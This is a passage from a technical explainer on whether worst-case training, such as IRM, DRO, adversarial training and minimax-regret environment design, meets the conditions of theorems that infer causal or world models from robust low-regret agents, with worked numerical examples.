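*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that even the exact version of IRM needs many environments. Suppose two background features have means of 2 and 1 for positive examples in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature varies between environments, but their sum always has a mean of 3 or −3. If the noise is the same in both environments, a predictor can use the sum and still pass IRM's test. In a new environment with means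 of −2 and −1, the sum would predict the wrong label. A third training environment with means of 1 and 1 would rule out every such combination. For linear problems of this kind, IRM reliably finds the invariant predictor only if there are more environments than background features, which is unlikely for images.

For nonlinear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the background near the training data and uses it everywhere else. Almost no training examples fall where the predictor uses the background, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all examples fall there, and if the background correlations are reversed, the predictor is almost always wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Training environments that covered nearly all possible backgrounds would rule it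 out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training or DRO would then do just as well as IRM.

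## Does worst-case training meet the conditions of theorems that infer a world model from robustness?

Nobody has shown that any current method of worst-case training fully meets the conditions of these theorems. The main theorems assume that an agent has low regret over a very wide set of shifts or goals and adjusts its behaviour to each one. Adversarial training and DRO train a single predictor to have low loss over a much narrower set. Training an agent on levels where its regret is highest comes closest to what the theorems assume. A newer theorem assumes only low average regret, but the average has to cover the right goals.

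### Low regret under every shift

Richens and Everitt's theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, concerns an agent that makes one decision in an environment of several variables, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The theorem has three main assumptions:

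- The agent has a policy for every mixture of local interventions, and its regret under each is at most $\delta$.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.

If the regret is zero, then except in finely balanced environments, the policies determine the exact causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the agent's utility. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment.

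The proof uses the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$, both are 0 or 1, and $Y$ is 1 in 80% of cases when $X$ is 1. The agent guesses $Y$ and scores 1 if it is right. If we set $X$ to 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise set $Y$ to 0, then $Y$ is 1 with probability $0.8q$, so an optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when $q$ passes 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can work out the hidden probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Similar mixtures with $X$ set to 0 show whether $X$ affects $Y$. If $Y$ caused $X$ instead, setting $X$ would not change the agent's guesses.

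An agent with regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.76 and 0.84.

### A low failure rate on every goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

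The theorem assumes that on every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Here $\delta$ is the *failure rate*. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have the same bound at a depth of 451, so even a poor agent must know a lot if it keeps a fixed share of the best possible success on very long goals. An agent may still treat a rare transition as impossible. For a transition probability of 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.021, which is larger than the probability itself.

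This proof also depends on when the agent switches between two options. The agent's first action commits it to trying to make a transition happen either at most $k$ times in 25 trials or more than $k$ times. (Each trial takes two subgoals and the first action takes one, which gives a depth of 51.) If the transition's probability is 0.5, the two options are equally good at $k=12$. At $k=11$, the "at most" option succeeds 34.5% of the time and the other 65.5%, so choosing "at most" would give a failure rate of 47% relative to the better option. An agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must therefore start choosing "at most" at $k=12$ or $k=13$, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. Either estimate is off by 0.02, while the general bound allows an error of 0.105.

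An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model. It must know which action is most likely to lead to the target, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If one part of the state influences another within a single time step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is the cause, but it would need to know this to predict the effect of intervening on either one.

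In both theorems, the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could calculate the model from its policy. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### How the training methods compare

| | What varies | Width of the set | Criterion | Response to a shift or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 theorem | Variables in the environment | All mixtures of local interventions | Regret | A policy for each known shift |
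| 2025 theorem | Goals | All goals up to a given depth | Success relative to the best policy | A policy for each known goal |
| Adversarial training | Pixels | Small changes | Risk | One fixed predictor |
| Group DRO | Group weights | All mixtures of known groups | Risk | One fixed predictor |
| Minimax-regret environment design | Levels, sometimes tasks too | Whatever the designer can produce | Estimated regret | One policy that reacts to the level it sees |

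Environment design makes changes closest to those the theorems require, because it can move obstacles, change the terrain or set new tasks. Group DRO changes only how common each group is. Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among their examples of shifts caused by interventions, but the worst change to one pixel depends on the other pixels and the label, so it isn't a local intervention. Adversarial training also uses only changes that should leave the right answer the same, whereas the proof relies on shifts that change the best decision. Anchor regression protects against interventions, but only along directions in which the training data already varied.

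None of these methods covers a set of shifts as wide as the 2024 theorem requires. In the guessing example, suppose we know only that the agent does well when $q$ is at least 0.9. It then always guesses 1, which would be right for any hidden probability above 0.56, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.8. Group DRO covers every mixture of its groups, but there are usually only a few groups. Environment design can cover a huge number of levels, but only of the kinds its generator can produce. Richens and Everitt expect that one could still recover part of the causal model from an agent that is robust to a smaller set of shifts.

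The 2025 theorem's set of goals may also be too wide for real agents. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a suboptimal deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the goal. Losses can add up over a long goal. An agent that loses 1% of the best possible success at each subgoal has about 10% of it left after 230 subgoals. The paper therefore replaces the single bound for all goals with separate guarantees for individual transitions, which allows an agent to model some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly.

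Environment design is the only method in the table that uses regret. A predictor chosen by worst-case risk can still have large regret under the less noisy shifts, as in Agarwal and Zhang's example of guessing a mean.

### Fixed and adaptive robustness

The 2024 theorem assumes a suitable policy for each known shift, while adversarial training and DRO train one predictor to do well under all of them. In the previous section's thermometer example, the fixed predictor that guards against unlimited calibration errors uses only the patient's exposure to the virus and has a mean squared error of 1. An agent that knows the calibration error can subtract it from the reading and keep its mean squared error at 0.5. The fixed predictor therefore has a regret of 0.5 compared with this agent, however large the calibration error is.

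To correct for miscalibration, the adaptive agent has to know that it changes the thermometer's reading but not the illness. The fixed predictor doesn't need this knowledge because it gives the thermometer a weight of zero, so we can't learn from the predictor how the thermometer works.

A fixed policy could in principle meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem, because an agent that does well without being told the shift would do equally well if it were told and ignored the information. But a fixed policy can't do well when two shifts call for opposite decisions and it can't tell them apart. In the guessing example, one intervention sets $Y$ to 0 and another sets it to 1. A policy that always makes the same guess has a regret of 1 under one of them, and a policy that guesses at random has a regret of 0.5 under both. A fixed predictor has low regret across a set of shifts only if the same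 response to each input is nearly optimal under all of them, and an observer then has few changes of decision to learn from.

An agent may also work out the shift from experience. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. They prove that if two environments lead to the same state but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually have different memories when it reaches that state.

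For example, suppose the agent always reaches the state after two steps, a wrong action there loses 1 unit of reward, and rewards shrink by 10% per step. If the agent's expected return is within 0.1 of the best in both environments, the distributions of its memory must differ by at least 0.75 in total variation, where 1 means no overlap. The memory might still hold only one fact, such as whether the floor is slippery. To recover how the environment responds to actions, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the agent's memory is good enough to predict the values of a family of test goals.

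Environment design can produce this kind of adaptation, because the agent sees at least part of each level and can act differently in different levels. Because it also uses regret, minimax-regret environment design is the best match for the theorems. But its equilibrium only guarantees that the largest regret is as small as possible, and that can still be large if the agent can't tell some levels apart. In practice, the methods also rely on rough estimates of regret, and training may stop far from the equilibrium.

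### Is the worst case necessary?

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes success on every goal up to depth $n$, but their proof uses only about $n$ either-or goals for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so 25 trials for each would take roughly 50,000 goals, a tiny fraction of all the goals up to depth $n$.

The goals can also be simpler. "At most 12 times in 25 trials" allows almost 17 million different orders of success and failure, but Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, needs only choices between two fixed sequences of outcomes. For example, if a transition has a probability of 0.2, an optimal agent prefers to bet on seven failures in a row (21%) over one success (20%), but on one success over eight failures in a row (17%). This switch alone shows that the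 probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

Nayebi goes further and assumes only low average regret on a family of either-or goals. The family includes every transition and every threshold $k$ from 0 to $n$, where $n$ is now the number of trials. With one choice of the theorem's constants, and $\bar\delta$ for the average regret, the bound is

$$\text{average error}\;\le\;\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta+O(1/n)$$

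For 1,000 trials and an average regret of 0.01, the first two terms add up to 0.07. The policy may choose its actions at random, which the 2025 theorem doesn't allow.

An average regret of 0.01 over 1,000 goals is compatible with total failure on ten of them. With 25 trials, each transition has 26 thresholds, so 1,000 goals cover about 38 transitions. If the ten failures all concern one transition with a probability of 0.5, Nayebi's estimate of that probability can fall to 0.1 or less while the other estimates stay accurate. The average error across the transitions is then about 0.01, as the theorem allows, but a plan that relies on this transition may fail.

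In a large environment, an agent can have low average regret without knowing which transitions are possible. The probabilities of moving from one state to each of 1,000 states must add up to 1, so they average 0.001. An agent that always bets that a transition is rare is right about nearly all of them. If every action has five equally likely outcomes, this agent's average regret is about 0.001. For the bound to be useful here, the average regret would have to be much lower, or the test would have to focus on transitions that can happen.

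Whether training meets the condition of the average-case theorem depends on the choice of training goals rather than on worst-case performance. Suppose an agent has an average regret of 0.01 in training. If the test goals make up half of its training, its average regret on them is at most 0.02. If they make up 1% of its training, it may fail all of them. Ordinary training is unlikely to include many goals like "make this transition happen at most 12 times in 25 trials", so the agent's skill would have to generalize to them. Nayebi likewise notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Training on high-regret goals could help by giving difficult test goals more weight, if the generator can produce them.

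### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes extended the 2025 theorem to policies that choose actions at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, so its choices would give no information. The extension also has a weaker bound, which rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for a probability of 0.5, 25 trials and a failure rate of 0.1.

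The result still holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, but Cifuentes cautions that the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. If every state looks the same and the goals mention only what the agent can observe, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

Nayebi instead asks what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent with low enough average regret must represent them differently in memory. A single bet shows only whether the agent considers an outcome more or less likely than not. Recovering the actual probability requires comparing the outcome with lotteries that have different chances of winning.

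### What a successful test can show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 goals at random from the 50,000 in the example above, and the agent does well on all of them. The tester can be 95% confident that the agent would do badly on fewer than about 0.3% of the goals, but that could still be nearly 150 goals. This is good evidence that the agent's average regret on that family is low, but it doesn't bound its regret on every goal. Success on 12 hand-designed mazes is even weaker evidence, because the mazes aren't a random sample of the goals in any of these theorems.

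Checking the premise can also require knowing the transition probability that the theorem is supposed to reveal. To calculate an agent's failure rate on an either-or goal, the tester needs the best possible chance of success, which depends on that probability. Lu and colleagues' certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input. A tester who already knows it can compare it directly with the estimate from the agent's choices. Without it, the tester can still extract an estimate but can't be sure how accurate it is.

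An agent may have an accurate model without meeting a theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Yet at a goal depth of 50, the probabilities extracted from agents trained on 10,000 steps had an average error of only 0.034, compared with 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the extraction method can work when a model is present, but not that an agent trained without one would develop it.
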